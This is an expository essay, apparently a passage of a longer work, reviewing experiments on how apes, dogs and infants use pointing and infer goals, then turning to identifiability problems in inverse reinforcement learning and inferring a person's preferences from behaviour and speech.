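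Hopkins, Russell and colleagues (2013) responded by testing a different kind of request in *Are Chimpanzees Really So Poor at Understanding Imperative Pointing?*. Each of their 35 chimpanzees, at the Yerkes primate centre in the United States, had a small stone to give back. Two plastic pipes led out of the cage, 60 centimetres apart, and the experimenter pointed to the one where the chimpanzee should put the stone. In the first session of 20 trials, the chimpanzees chose the right pipe 66 percent of the time, and 11 of them individually beat chance, including three that made no mistakes.

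Thirty of the 35 went on to get 16 out of 20 right within 20 sessions. Hopkins and colleagues then gave those 30 a third pipe, and they scored 71 percent in their first session, compared with about 33 percent expected from guessing. They had practiced a good deal by then, so the result shows that they could extend a skill to a new position, but it is little evidence of what they would do untaught.

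The early success is also open to question, because before the test an experimenter had taught each chimpanzee to post the stone into a single pipe while she pointed to it. Hopkins and colleagues did not record how many training sessions this took, and they accept that they cannot rule out an effect. They argue that the training might even have hurt performance by teaching the animals to post stones without looking at anyone. But it also rewarded them for using a pipe with a hand near it, which is all that the test required.

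They also find the idea of an ape that cannot understand requests rather odd. Captive apes point to ask people for food, so they would be making a gesture that they could not understand themselves. Apes that grew up with people have understood far harder requests. Kanzi, a bonobo, carried out spoken instructions such as "Put the telephone on the TV", and did so better than a two-year-old child.

### How close the finger was

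The experiments disagree much less once the position of the finger comes into the picture:

| Experiment with a point that marked the right choice | Position of hand or finger | Correct | Individuals above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacLean and Hare, hidden food | about 5 cm away | 73% | 19 of 40 |
| MacLean and Hare, visible food | about 5 cm away | 69% | 8 of 20 |
| Hopkins and colleagues, two pipes | 5 to 10 cm away | 66% | 11 of 35 |
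| MacLean and Hare, visible food | about 25 cm away | 57% | 2 of 16 |
| Herrmann and Tomasello, helper | 80 to 100 cm away | 56% | 2 of 12 |
| Kirchhofer and colleagues, request | about 240 cm away | 51% | none of 20 |
| MacLean and Hare, visible food | held at the chest | 49% | none of 16 |

These apes had different histories and chose between different things, so distance may not be the cause. But MacLean and Hare varied distance with largely the same animals, and apes with a helper did significantly worse when his finger stayed at his chest than when his hand was beside the food. (In the chest version, he also stopped pointing before the ape could choose.) They describe earlier work by Povinelli and others that also suggests distance matters. Chimpanzees learned to search the container a person pointed to when the finger came within a few centimetres of it, but no longer did so reliably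 when the person stood a metre away.

A hand beside a container makes that container more noticeable, so an ape can succeed without understanding what the hand is for. When the finger is distant, the ape has to pick out the target and then find a reason to care about it. The table doesn't show which step fails. MacLean and Hare could not reliably tell where their apes were looking when the finger was 25 centimetres away or at the chest, so those apes may have failed to follow the finger's direction.

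The distance between the containers may itself matter. Clark, Elsherif and Leavens (2019), in *Ontogeny vs. phylogeny in primate/canid comparisons*, cite a 2009 report by Mulcahy and Call that three species of great ape did better with containers far apart. Two containers close in front of an ape may distract it from the person, and a long walk to the wrong one gives it a reason to pay attention. Kirchhofer and colleagues suggest instead that the apes did not have to work out which of two things the person meant. The containers were so far apart that only one was in view at a time, so an ape had only to set off left or right to come upon a cup. Kirchhofer's own chimpanzees also had to walk to fetch an object, but this did not help them.

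### Unequal cages and unequal childhoods

Clark and colleagues pooled 71 studies of the object choice task, with 2,534 animals, and found that researchers had not tested dogs and primates on equal terms. About 99 percent of the primates had a barrier between themselves and the experimenter, compared with fewer than 1 percent of the dogs. About 91 percent of the dogs had lived in close daily contact with people, compared with 6 percent of the primates. Only Kirchhofer and colleagues gave dogs a pointing cue both with and without a barrier, and the barrier lowered the dogs' scores from 12.2 to 10.1 out of 16.

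Some differences in how the animals were tested should have made the task easier for the primates. Experimenters held the finger within 40 centimetres of the target for 84 percent of the primates but only 26 percent of the dogs, and they usually kept pointing until a primate had chosen. However, the pooled data are mixed on whether a nearer finger helps. Primates that saw only one kind of point did better with near fingers, while those that saw several kinds did better with far ones.

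The analysis is convincing evidence that nobody should use these scores to rank dogs above apes, but much weaker evidence that apes would succeed if researchers treated them like dogs. Only three primates, all infant chimpanzees, were tested without a barrier. For most kinds of point, there were too few primates with different upbringings to compare, so the clearest effects of experience came from comparing groups of dogs. The pooled data also didn't support the idea that apes need widely spaced containers. The only significant link Clark and colleagues found in primates, in a sample of 24, was in the opposite direction.

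*The mismeasure of ape social cognition* (Leavens, Bard and Hopkins, 2017) argues that comparisons of apes with children have the same faults. It examined nine well-known studies that had found children superior. In all nine, the apes were in cages and the children were not, and the apes came from institutions where they had seen little of people's everyday giving, taking and pointing. In eight of the nine, the two groups' ages did not overlap. One study compared 12-month-old infants with apes whose average age was 19 years.

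Leavens and colleagues show that one such difference, the distance to the object, can affect whether apes gesture from where they are. In an experiment by van der Goot and others, about half the infants pointed at an unreachable toy from where they were, while all ten apes first walked as close as they could to some unreachable food. But the toy was less than 2 metres away, while the food was 6 metres away. When Leavens and others offered food to 166 chimpanzees at distances similar to those between the infants and the toy, about half gestured without moving closer.

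A 1997 experiment found that children aged two and a half to three were better than apes at using a point to find hidden objects. Two of the eight apes, an orangutan called Chantek and a chimpanzee called Erika, had grown up in human surroundings. Leavens compared the children with only those two and found that the two groups did about equally well. Two animals is a very small sample, but this comparison was the fairest because these apes had been raised more like the children.

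These criticisms are much weaker against the comparison between a forbidding hand gesture and a helpful point. Herrmann and Tomasello's apes had the same upbringing, panel and cups in both conditions, so a barrier cannot explain why they did better with a rival than with a helper, though it might explain why they did worse than dogs.

### Unable, unwilling or badly tested

Yamamoto (2021), in *“Unwilling” versus “Unable”*, applies the distinction from the old test to the apes' own behaviour. An animal that does not do something may still be able to, and chimpanzees seem to have the mental abilities for some social behaviours that they do not show in everyday life. Researchers once denied that apes understood goals and later had to reverse that view, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

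The claim that apes cannot use pointing at all is no longer tenable. Sandra and Frodo used a pointing finger nearly a metre from the cup, and a third of the Yerkes chimpanzees used a nearer one from the first session. A defender of the separate ability can still say that these animals have learned to obey a pointing hand as an order to go somewhere, a possibility Herrmann and Tomasello raise for dogs and for apes with long experience of people. An animal that had learned this could find the food without understanding that someone was informing it, and the scores don't rule this out.

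Flawed methods explain much of the gap between apes and other species, and perhaps most of it. They do not explain why some apes followed a finger with their eyes and then chose the other container, or why 20 chimpanzees willingly fetched objects but ignored which one the person wanted. On balance, the evidence favours a weak spontaneous tendency to follow pointing. Most apes raised without human upbringing do not treat a distant finger as meant for them, though some do, and many more can learn to use a near one. The contrast with reaching has less evidence behind it, from the 2004 experiment and 12 apes in Leipzig, and needs a larger replication in which the forbidding hand again marks the food.

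Even a weak tendency is a problem for anyone who expects skill at reading goals to bring skill at reading signals. For most of the Leipzig apes, having a friendly experimenter who had just shared her bananas did not remove the difference. Practice helps, as it should if signals are one more kind of behaviour, but what the apes learn may be tied to the particular gesture. MacLean and Hare suggest trying gestures that apes have never seen, such as pointing with a foot. An ape that has learned a rule about hands should fail, while one that understands that the person is showing it something should choose the right cup.

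## Dogs and children: following signals and understanding goals

Most apes that grew up with little human company seem to learn more from seeing a person reach for something than from seeing a person point at it. That alone doesn't show that inferring goals and following signals are separate abilities, because pointing may be a harder test of the same ability. The case for two abilities would be much stronger if some other animal followed signals well but inferred goals poorly, and dogs are the usual candidate.

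In *Making inferences about the location of hidden food*, Bräuer, Kaminski and colleagues (2006) compared how well dogs and apes find hidden food. They expected dogs to be especially good at using human signals, such as pointing, and apes at using physical evidence, such as the noise food makes in a shaken cup. The overall results strongly supported this "social dog, causal ape" hypothesis.

But a rattling cup is evidence of where the food is, not of what anyone wants. An animal could be poor at working out why a cup rattles and still be good at working out why a person is reaching toward it. The study therefore shows an animal that is good with signals, but it doesn't show whether that animal is poor at understanding goals, which the opposite case also requires.

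Wobber and Hare (2009) asked whether dogs' social skill extends beyond cooperating and communicating with people. They taught dogs and chimpanzees which of two options, either people or objects, led to food, and then switched the two. Chimpanzees adjusted to the switch more quickly with people than with objects. Dogs did not, which suggests that their skill with people may be quite narrow.

### Puppies, wolves and foxes

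Riedel, Schumann and colleagues (2007), in *The early ontogeny of human-dog communication*, compared puppies of 6, 8, 16 and 24 weeks and found that even the youngest could use a pointing gesture to find food. Puppies that young are a good test of whether dogs follow a pointing finger only because hands have fed them all their lives, since they have had little time to learn. Bray and colleagues (2021) tested 375 retriever puppies at about eight weeks and estimated that genes accounted for over 40 percent of the variation in how well they followed a point.

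Wolves are worse at following human pointing, even when people raise them. In an experiment by Salomons and colleagues (2021), the wolf puppies had spent more time with people than the dog puppies had, yet 17 of 31 dog puppies followed a pointing gesture more often than expected by chance, and none of 26 wolf puppies did. Other researchers have got wolves to follow pointing, but mainly with special training and a finger close to the food.

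Breeders on a farm in Siberia spent more than 40 years selecting foxes only for how readily they approached people. Hare and colleagues (2005) found that kits from this line used human pointing about as well as dog puppies did, and better than kits from an ordinary farm line. If that is right, breeding for tameness alone may be enough to produce some skill with signals. This would fit the view that cooperation turns one ability into the other, since a tame fox differs from a wild one mainly in its attitude to people. But a fox that isn't afraid also spends more time looking at people's hands, which might be enough for it to learn to use pointing.

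Experience matters too. Several studies have found that dogs in shelters and kennels follow pointing less well than pet dogs do. So puppies seem to start with a tendency to follow pointing, which life with people then strengthens.

### The finger and the glance

The largest test of the tendency so far, *ManyDogs 1* (Espinosa, Stevens and colleagues, 2023), found very little of it. Twenty research sites ran the same experiment. A person hid a treat under one of two cups a metre apart, then pointed across her body for two seconds, with her finger about 30 centimetres from the cup with the treat. In half the trials, she first made eye contact, said the dog's name and added "look!" in a high voice. In the other half, she kept her eyes on the floor and cleared her throat.

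The 455 dogs that completed the test chose correctly 53 percent of the time when she addressed them and 52 percent when she did not. Both figures are significantly above chance, but even a tiny effect would be significant in a sample this large. A dog would score 53 percent if it followed the finger in 6 trials out of 100 and guessed in the rest. Many dogs mostly went to the same side, whatever she did.

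These results were surprising because, in an earlier experiment that Espinosa and colleagues describe, dogs followed a point when the person looked at them but not when she looked down at her own arm. Their own pilot study, with 61 dogs in Vienna, had also found a benefit from being addressed (60 percent against 53), but the main experiment did not.

Espinosa and colleagues suspect that the gesture was hard to notice because the person never looked at the cup, so they don't conclude that dogs can't follow pointing. But in two smaller studies, dogs chose correctly around 70 percent of the time with a similar gesture and a finger four times as far away, so the gesture can't easily explain the whole result. The habit of publishing mainly positive results may also have inflated the earlier scores. Espinosa and colleagues warn against reading much into the fact that eye contact made no difference,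 because if dogs hardly follow the finger at all, the experiment can't show whether being addressed helps them understand it.

Völter, Gerwisch and colleagues (2025), in *Using mobile eye tracking to study dogs’ understanding of human referential communication*, put goggles with small cameras on 20 dogs to see where they looked. The person always spoke the dog's name and made eye contact first. She then gave one of four cues or none:

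| What the person did | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Pointed and looked at the bowl | 72% |
| Pointed only | 64% |
| Looked only | 57% |
| Pretended to throw a ball toward the bowl | 50% |
| Gave no cue | 42% |

The fake throw is a good control because it drew the dogs' eyes to the correct side about as much as pointing did. But after a throw, the dogs rarely went on to look at the bowl, and they chose at random. After a point, their eyes more often moved from the hand to the bowl. So dogs may treat a pointing hand as referring to something, while a throwing hand only makes them look that way. But the sample was small, and only pointing combined with looking did significantly better than the throw.

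### Information or an order

A dog that goes where a person points may have understood the gesture to mean "the food is there", or only "go there", as some of the successful apes perhaps did.

Pointing at the wrong cup can test whether a dog takes the gesture as information or as an order. A dog that takes it as information should ignore it when it knows the food is elsewhere, while a dog that takes it as an order should follow it anyway. In a 2003 experiment by Szetei and others, dogs that could smell where the food was still followed a false point 79 percent of the time, which looks like obedience. But in *Do domestic dogs interpret pointing as a command?* (Scheider, Kaminski and colleagues, 2012), dogs that had seen the food being hidden followed a false point only about 30 percent of the time.

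The two results can be reconciled without any orders. Suppose a dog expects a finger to be right four times in five. If it has seen the food go under the left cup and is 95 percent sure of this, a point to the right lowers its belief in the left cup to

(0.95 × 0.2) / (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8) = 0.83

and it should trust its eyes. If it has only smelled the food and is 70 percent sure, the same point lowers its belief to 0.37, and it should follow the finger. The numbers are invented, but dogs do seem to rely little on smell in these tasks. In the ManyDogs experiment, they scored 51 percent when smell was all they had to go on.

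Scheider and colleagues also varied the person's authority. If pointing were an order, it should matter whether the person stays to enforce it. Dogs told not to take a piece of food usually obey while the person is in the room and take it once she has left. Her leaving made no difference to how they responded to pointing. It also made no difference whether an adult or a small child pointed, although dogs obeyed an adult's "sit" 58 percent of the time and a child's only 21 percent.

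Even so, dogs that had seen the food hidden went to the empty cup more often when someone pointed to it than when nobody did. Scheider and colleagues accept that dogs may take pointing as a command to some extent. An experiment by Tauzin and others supports this. A person pointed to one of two toys, and the toys were then swapped. The dogs preferred the place she had pointed to over the toy, so they seem to have remembered the place better than the toy. In the kitchen, a helper like this would go to the correct end of the shelf and bring back whatever was now there.

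Tone of voice also seems to matter. In *Domestic Dogs Use Contextual Information and Tone of Voice*, Scheider, Grassmann and colleagues (2011) found that dogs searched for longer after a point in a high, friendly voice than after one in a low, commanding voice, which tended to make them sit. They also searched longer where they had found food before. Both findings are hard to explain if dogs treat a point purely as an order, since an order to go somewhere should work at least as well in a commanding voice.

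Dogs probably treat a point mostly as a useful clue, but also have some tendency to go where the hand directs them. This falls short of understanding Tomasello's embedded intention. A dog can learn or inherit the rule that something good tends to be where people point without considering that the person wants it to know something is there.

### What dogs make of people's goals

For dogs to be the opposite case, they should also do badly with goals. The evidence here has moved in their favour.

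Schünemann, Keller and colleagues (2021), in *Dogs distinguish human intentional and unintentional action*, gave 51 dogs a version of the "unwilling or unable" test that others had used with chimpanzees and infants. A person passed treats through a gap in a clear partition. Then she either pulled a treat back on purpose, dropped it as if by accident, or failed to get it through because something blocked the gap. Each time the treat ended up on her side, and the dog could walk around to get it. Dogs waited longest when she withheld the treat on purpose. On average, they spent 43 percent of their total waiting time in that condition, 32 percent after the clumsy drop and 25 percent when the gap was blocked.

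Völter, Lonardo and colleagues (2023), in *Unwilling or unable?*, tried to rule out two other explanations for this result. Dogs often get food that falls on the floor, so they may have approached because the treat was dropped. The person had also said "ha-ha!" when teasing and "oops!" when clumsy, and pets may know what usually follows those sounds. In two new experiments with 96 dogs in all, the person made no sound and the dogs could not reach her side. The dogs still reacted more impatiently when she teased them than when she was unable to give them the food. Software that tracked their bodies in three dimensions also detected the difference, so the evidence doesn't depend only on human observers, who may have seen what they hoped to see.

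Dogs also seem to pass the standard infant test of goal tracking. In *Do Domestic Dogs Understand Human Actions as Goal-Directed?* (Marshall-Pescini, Ceretta and Prato-Previde, 2014), dogs watched a person repeatedly approach one of two objects. After the objects swapped places, the dogs looked longer when she went to the other object than when she took a new path to the old one. They did not do this when a black box moved in her place.

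A simpler explanation for some of this is that the dogs, like the chimpanzees, may just have learned what each movement leads to. This is more likely for dogs because people constantly train them with food. Völter and colleagues also found that the dogs showed no measurable preference for either experimenter afterwards. A dog that understood that one person was mean and the other merely unlucky might be expected to prefer the unlucky one.

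Dogs look most like the opposite case when it comes to helping. According to Schünemann and colleagues, dogs help only if a person explicitly communicates her goal or if they want the thing themselves. Bräuer, Schönefeld and Call (2013) gave dogs a button that opened a door to a small room. The dogs pressed it when there was food inside. When the room held only a key that a person wanted, they were much more likely to press the button if she pointed at it than if she just tried to get in. Children of 18 months, by contrast, often help without being asked.

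The dogs may still have understood what she wanted. Pointing at a button also tells a dog what to do, and a dog that knew she wanted to get in might not have known that the button would help, or might not have cared. Research on whether dogs volunteer information has the same difficulty. Kaminski, Neumann and colleagues (2011) took the view stated in their title, *Dogs, Canis familiaris, communicate with humans to request but not to inform*. *Do Dogs Provide Information Helpfully?* found that dogs gazed longer at a hidden object when the person needed it, which may show a wish to help, though the paper notes that her high-pitched voice may just have excited them.

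Dogs follow signals less reliably than their reputation suggests, and they distinguish at least some intentions behind similar actions, so they are not a clear opposite case. Their reluctance to help without a signal could come from a weakness in reading goals, but there are at least two other good explanations.

### From grasping to pointing in the first year

Children eventually learn to do both, so it is interesting which they learn first. Woodward (1998) designed the test that the dogs later took. Infants watched an arm repeatedly reach onto a stage and grasp one of two toys until they grew bored. The experimenters then swapped the toys' positions. On each trial after the swap, the arm either followed its old path to the other toy or took a new path to the original one. Nine-month-olds looked longer when the arm grasped the other toy, which suggests that they had seen the earlier reaches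 as aimed at the original toy. Six-month-olds did the same, and five-month-olds showed a weaker effect. The effect disappeared when a rod touched the toy instead of a hand.

By nine months, infants can also tell an adult who is unwilling from one who is unable, and Marsh and colleagues (2010) reported signs of this at six months.

Children come to understand pointing later. Behne, Carpenter and Tomasello (2005) played a hiding game with 60 children aged 14, 18 and 24 months. An adult hid a toy in one of two containers, then pointed at the right one or looked at it meaningfully. Children of all three ages used these cues to find the toy. Citing this work, Espinosa and colleagues say children follow a point only when the adult has made clear that it is meant for them. In a later study by Behne and others (2012), most 12-month-olds also succeeded, and those who understood pointing better tended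 to point better themselves.

These ages could reflect how hard the tests are, since watching a stage is easier than remembering a game, choosing a container and walking over to it. Woodward and Guajardo (2002) partly addressed this by adapting the stage test so that the arm pointed at a toy instead of grasping it. Twelve-month-olds reacted when the arm pointed at a new toy, but nine-month-olds did not. So even when tested in roughly the same way, infants connect a grasping hand with its object several months before they connect a pointing hand with one.

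In a large study across many laboratories, Lucca and colleagues (2025) tested the well-known claim that infants prefer a character who helps another up a hill to one who pushes it down. The infants, aged about 5 to 10 months, chose the helper roughly half the time. This doesn't directly contradict Woodward, since an infant could see what the climber wanted and not care who helped it. But it is a reason to be cautious about results from small studies of infants, and about how much weight to put on what very young infants conclude from watching others pursue their goals.

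### Knowing that one is being addressed

Gergely Csibra and György Gergely, psychologists who study infants, think that children start reading some signals long before they understand pointing. In *Natural pedagogy* (2009), they propose that human infants come prepared to learn from people who teach them. Infants notice signs that someone is addressing them, such as eye contact, their own name and the sing-song voice adults use with babies. They then expect the person to refer to something. They also tend to assume that what they learn is true in general, so a child who sees how to open one jar assumes that other jars open the same way.

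This would explain how a learner recognises a signal, which the choice model left open. According to Csibra and Gergely, infants recognise signals by a few cues that they are born ready to respond to.

Senju and Csibra (2008) found that six-month-olds followed an adult's gaze to an object if she had first looked at them or spoken to them in a baby-directed voice, but not if something else had drawn their attention to her head. Szufnarowska and colleagues (2014), however, found that infants also followed gaze after the adult shivered, which attracts attention but doesn't signal that she is addressing them. Gredebäck and colleagues (2018) also found gaze following at six months without any of these cues. Eye contact may therefore work mainly by making babies pay attention.

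There is also doubt about the idea that being addressed changes what infants learn. Yoon, Johnson and Csibra (2008) reported that nine-month-olds remembered what an object looked like if an adult had pointed it out to them, and where it was if she had only reached for it. Silverstein and colleagues (2019) twice failed to replicate this. The theory may still be right about older children, but the evidence from the first year is now rather mixed.

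### What the order of ages can show

Infants probably first connect a reach with its object at around six months, then distinguish someone who is unwilling from someone who is unable by about nine months, and between 12 and 14 months use a point to find something hidden. They are sensitive to eyes and voices throughout, though it isn't clear when this becomes an understanding that someone is telling them something.

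This order is consistent with all three views of signal reading. If signals are one more kind of behaviour, infants would need some months of seeing pointing paired with other evidence before they learned what it means. If reading signals takes a separate ability, that ability would appear around the first birthday. If understanding signals depends on cooperation, infants would start to understand pointing once they began treating adults as partners, which also happens at about that age. The order rules out only the idea that children must understand pointing before they can understand reaching.

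The order in which the two skills appear also can't show that the second depends on the first. Most babies sit up before they say a word, but nobody thinks sitting teaches them to talk. Goal reading and signal reading could both depend on something else that improves during the year, such as memory or control over attention.

Changing one skill and measuring the other would be better evidence. Sommerville, Woodward and Needham (2005) did something similar for an earlier pair of skills, grasping and reading goals. They gave three-month-olds, who were too young to grasp, mittens that stuck to toys so they could pick them up. Infants who used the mittens first then reacted to a change of goal much as older infants do. The matching experiment for pointing would be to give infants extra practice at reading goals and see whether they understood pointing sooner.

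People who have one skill without the other would also be informative. Völter and colleagues cite eye-tracking studies in which autistic children paid little attention to what someone was pointing at, but were much more likely to look at it when the person did too. Carpenter, Pennington and Rogers (2001) found that autistic children did about as well as other children with developmental delays at working out what an adult had tried and failed to do. Together, these findings hint that autistic children, like apes, understand goals more easily than signals. However, the studies tested different children on different tasks, and a child who seldom looks at a pointing hand may still understand it when she does.

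### The cost of trusting a teacher

A learner who assumes someone is teaching her can learn a lot from very little, but she can also learn things the teacher never meant. When an adult hides a toy in one place several times and then, in full view, hides it in another, ten-month-olds often search the first place. Topál and colleagues found in 2008 that infants made this mistake less often when the adult didn't look at or talk to them. Perhaps the adult's looks and speech led infants to take the first few rounds as a lesson about where such toys are kept.

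*Differential Sensitivity to Human Communication in Dogs, Wolves, and Human Infants* (Topál et al., 2009) showed that dogs make the same mistake. They made it in 75 percent of trials when the person engaged with them, 39 percent when she did not, and 17 percent when no person was visibly hiding the toy. Wolves raised by people showed no such pattern. *Do ostensive verbal signals have a unique importance when communicating with dogs?* points out that if eye contact only made dogs more attentive, it should have helped them find the toy in both places.

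When a different person did the hiding at the second place, the dogs stopped making the mistake, but the infants kept making it. The dogs seem to have treated the hiding as an instruction from the first person that no longer applied once she left, while the infants behaved as though they had learned a fact about the place. This is probably the best evidence that dogs and children who respond to the same signal may understand it differently.

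In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz and colleagues (2011) studied how teaching affects curiosity. They gave preschool children a toy that could do several things, including squeak when someone pulled a tube. An adult told some children that she would show them how the toy worked, then pulled the tube. Others saw an adult make it squeak by accident, saw a teacher who had to leave partway through her demonstration, or saw no demonstration. Children who had the full lesson mostly kept making the toy squeak, while the other children explored more widely and discovered more of what it could do.

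The taught children had good reason to explore less. Suppose the toy is equally likely to do one thing or four. A teacher who knows the toy and wants the child to learn about it will stop after the squeak if that is all it does. If it does four things, she might stop there one time in ten. After a complete lesson that shows only the squeak, the child's belief that the toy does nothing else should rise to 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.05), or 0.91. Someone who sets off the squeak by accident would have found only one thing either way, so the child's belief should stay at 0.50. An interrupted lesson is also weak evidence, because the teacher may have been about to show more.

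This is another case of pragmatic learning, which does worse when the teacher does not behave as the learner assumes, as Milli and Dragan's ranking predicts. In a second experiment, Bonawitz and colleagues found that children also explored less after overhearing an adult teach another child, but not after watching her teach an adult. The children seem to have considered whom the lesson was for before drawing conclusions from what the teacher left out.

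The effect has held up better than much of the infant work. Shneidman and colleagues (2016) found it in two-year-olds in the United States and in Yucatec Maya children in Mexico, who learn much more by watching and much less from direct lessons. Children don't trust every teacher equally. Gweon and colleagues (2014) let children see that a teacher had left out some of what one toy could do. When the same teacher showed them a single function of another toy, they explored it more thoroughly than children who had no reason to doubt their teacher.

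## What behaviour alone cannot settle

The experiments tested what apes, dogs and children conclude from a few seconds of someone's behaviour. But even an observer who watched a person forever and remembered everything might be unable to tell what that person wants. Identifiability is the question of whether any amount of evidence could single out one reward function.

### Many wants, one behaviour

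Suppose the observer already knows the person's complete policy, meaning what she does in every situation. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* worked out which reward functions would make a given policy the best one. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the answer as a set of inequalities, which must hold for every action a that she could have taken instead:

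(P* − Pₐ)(I − γP*)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R lists the reward for each situation. P* and Pₐ give the probabilities of moving from one situation to another under her policy and under action a, and I is the identity matrix. As before, γ makes later rewards count for less. The term (I − γP*)⁻¹R adds up the rewards to come, so the inequality means only that her choice leads to at least as much reward as action a would.

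If R is zero everywhere, every line becomes 0 ≥ 0. Someone who cared about nothing would have no reason to prefer one action to another, so anything she did would be optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* calls such reward functions silly, but points out that the zero reward is always a possible solution.

The noisy-rational choice model rules out the zero reward for anyone who has clear habits, because a person with nothing at stake would choose at random. It leaves a different ambiguity. Suppose a woman in the hall can go into the kitchen, where she can either take the honey, which ends the episode, or go back to the hall without it. Let γ be 0.9, and consider two reward functions:

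| | She likes honey | She likes the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Going into the kitchen | 0 | 9 |
| Taking the honey | 10 | 0 |
| Going back without it | 0 | −10 |

If she likes honey, fetching it is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10, or 9. If she likes the kitchen, it is worth 9 + 0.9 × 0, which is also 9. Walking in and straight out again is worth 0 in both cases. Every course of action that starts in the hall has the same value under both reward functions, so her behaviour can't show which one is hers.

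Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, measured this ambiguity for a close relative of the noisy-rational model. With n situations and k actions in each, a reward function contains n × k numbers. The policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each situation must add to 1. The n numbers left over represent how good it is to be in each situation, counting everything that may follow. Her behaviour shows that she would rather go into the kitchen than stay in the hall, but not how much of that preference is due to the kitchen itself and how much to what may follow.

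### What a change of surroundings can repair

If someone moves the honey to the hall table, a woman who likes honey will take it from there, while one who likes the kitchen will walk past it and stay in the kitchen if she can. Cao and colleagues proved that seeing the same person act in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount rates, is enough to determine her reward function up to a constant added to every reward, which doesn't change her choices. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions under which two or three experts who share a reward function but act in different environments also reveal it up to a constant.

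Amin and Singh illustrate this with a maze in which an agent always takes the shortest path to square x. The agent may value only x, or it may also value square y, which lies on the way. Its behaviour in a second maze shows that it values y. A third maze shows that it prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which gives some idea of how much more it values x.

They also describe what an observer could do if she could arrange any environment. She would first find the best and worst situations by offering the agent choices between pairs. She would then offer it a choice between each remaining situation for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst. Suppose honey is best and an empty jar is worst. If the agent is indifferent between tea and a gamble with a 60 percent chance of honey and a 40 percent chance of an empty jar, then tea is worth 0.6 on a scale from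 0 to 1. The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of situations.

Ordinary observers have much less control. Amin and Singh simulated an agent on a grid of 100 squares, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. When their learner observed the agent in a single maze, its largest error on any square averaged more than 5, even with the best of the many mazes and settings they tried.

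Observing an agent in different environments can therefore resolve much of the ambiguity about what it wants. But all these results assume that the observer knows how the agent's wants lead to its actions. An observer can know this for a simulated agent, because its designers wrote the rule, but nobody has written down the rule for a person.

### Cake every night

A man eats a slice of cake every night. At least three accounts of him fit:

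| What he wants | How he chooses | What a helper should do |
|---|---|---|
| Cake | Well | Buy cake |
| No cake | Perversely, always taking the option he likes least | Keep cake out of the house |
| Good health | Well in general, but he gives in to whatever is in front of him | Keep cake out of the house |

All three predict with certainty that he will eat cake tonight. By Bayes' rule, an observer who sees him do so should not change her belief in any of them, even after a thousand such nights.

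Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this problem is general. They use the word "planner" for the rule that turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including both his good sense and his failings. The observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the planner and the reward function. Unless she assumes something about the planner, she cannot rule out any reward function, because each one would produce the behaviour she saw when combined with some planner.

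Watching him in other environments does not rule out the perverse account. Let p be any planner and R any reward function, and let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as p would treat its opposite. Then −p combined with −R produces the same behaviour as p combined with R in every environment. More varied observations don't settle the willpower account either. If he leaves cake off his shopping list on Sunday, when he isn't hungry, that might suggest he wants to be healthy. But an observer could also conclude that he likes cake at night and a tidy shopping list on Sundays, and chooses perfectly well on both occasions.

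A machine can't avoid the problem by being careful. Suppose it either buys cake or keeps cake away, and the right choice is worth 1 to him and the wrong one −1. If it picks the wrong one, he loses 2 compared with the best he could have had. If it tosses a coin, he loses 1 on average, whatever he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and others that generalises this. Whatever the machine does, he may have preferences under which his loss is at least half what the worst possible mistake would cause.

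### Why the simplest account is not the true one

When many theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann found that this makes things worse, though they had expected it to help. They measure an account's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Any complete account of the man has to reproduce his behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a program that describes the behaviour and nothing else. Some absurd accounts are barely longer than that program. One is that he wants nothing and just behaves this way. Another is that he gets a reward of 1 for whatever he does and 0 for anything else. A third is that he gets −1 for whatever he does and always picks the worst option.

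A sensible account is longer because it has to separate his tastes from his failings. For instance, it has to specify how much weaker his will is after a bad day and why he can resist biscuits. Suppose his behaviour takes 10,000 bits to describe, an absurd account adds 50 and the sensible one adds 2,000. A standard simplicity rule halves an account's prior probability for each extra bit, so it would favour the absurd account by a factor of 2 to the power 1,950. The rule would also barely distinguish the sensible account from its mirror image, because adding two minus signs to a program takes very few bits.

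The claim about absurd accounts depends on the programming language, because someone could invent a language in which the true account takes a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and restrict their results to languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. They conjecture that every sensible account is long but do not prove it, partly because people's judgements of rationality vary between cultures and even in the same person from one day to the next. They also considered measures that count a program's running time as well as its length, and the absurd accounts still scored well.

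They conclude that a machine needs "normative assumptions", assumptions about what people want or how they reason that it can't learn from observation alone. People evidently share many of these, since they often agree about when a friend is being foolish, and a language model may learn some of them from what people write.

The perverse man is mostly a philosophical concern. A designer could exclude him by assuming that people generally do better than chance at getting what they want. But that assumption would not settle whether the real man likes cake or lacks willpower, because both are common. A helper who guesses wrong will either stock his kitchen with cake he is trying to give up or take away something he enjoys.

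### "Keep cake away from me"

If the man says "Keep cake away from me" while eating, this doesn't prove that his willpower is weak, though most people would think it does. Speaking is also an action, and a planner can produce speech that misleads us about what he wants as easily as it can produce misleading choices of food. He may say it because his wife is listening, or because he likes to sound disciplined.

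Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that he wants cake and that he wants to be without it. She gives his eating and his words each a reliability, meaning the chance that they point to what he really wants, and treats his nightly eating as a single habit:

| Reliability of his eating | Reliability of his words | Belief that he wants to be without cake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
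| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.86 |

His words change her mind only if she already believes they show what he wants more reliably than his eating does. If she thinks the two are equally reliable, she returns to her original view.

Her belief also depends on whether she counts each slice as separate evidence. In the bottom row, she trusts his words much more than his eating, but six nights of cake counted separately would bring her belief back down to 0.44. A machine that logs every slice and only one remark could easily make the mistake of counting this way, when the slices may all come from the same weakness.

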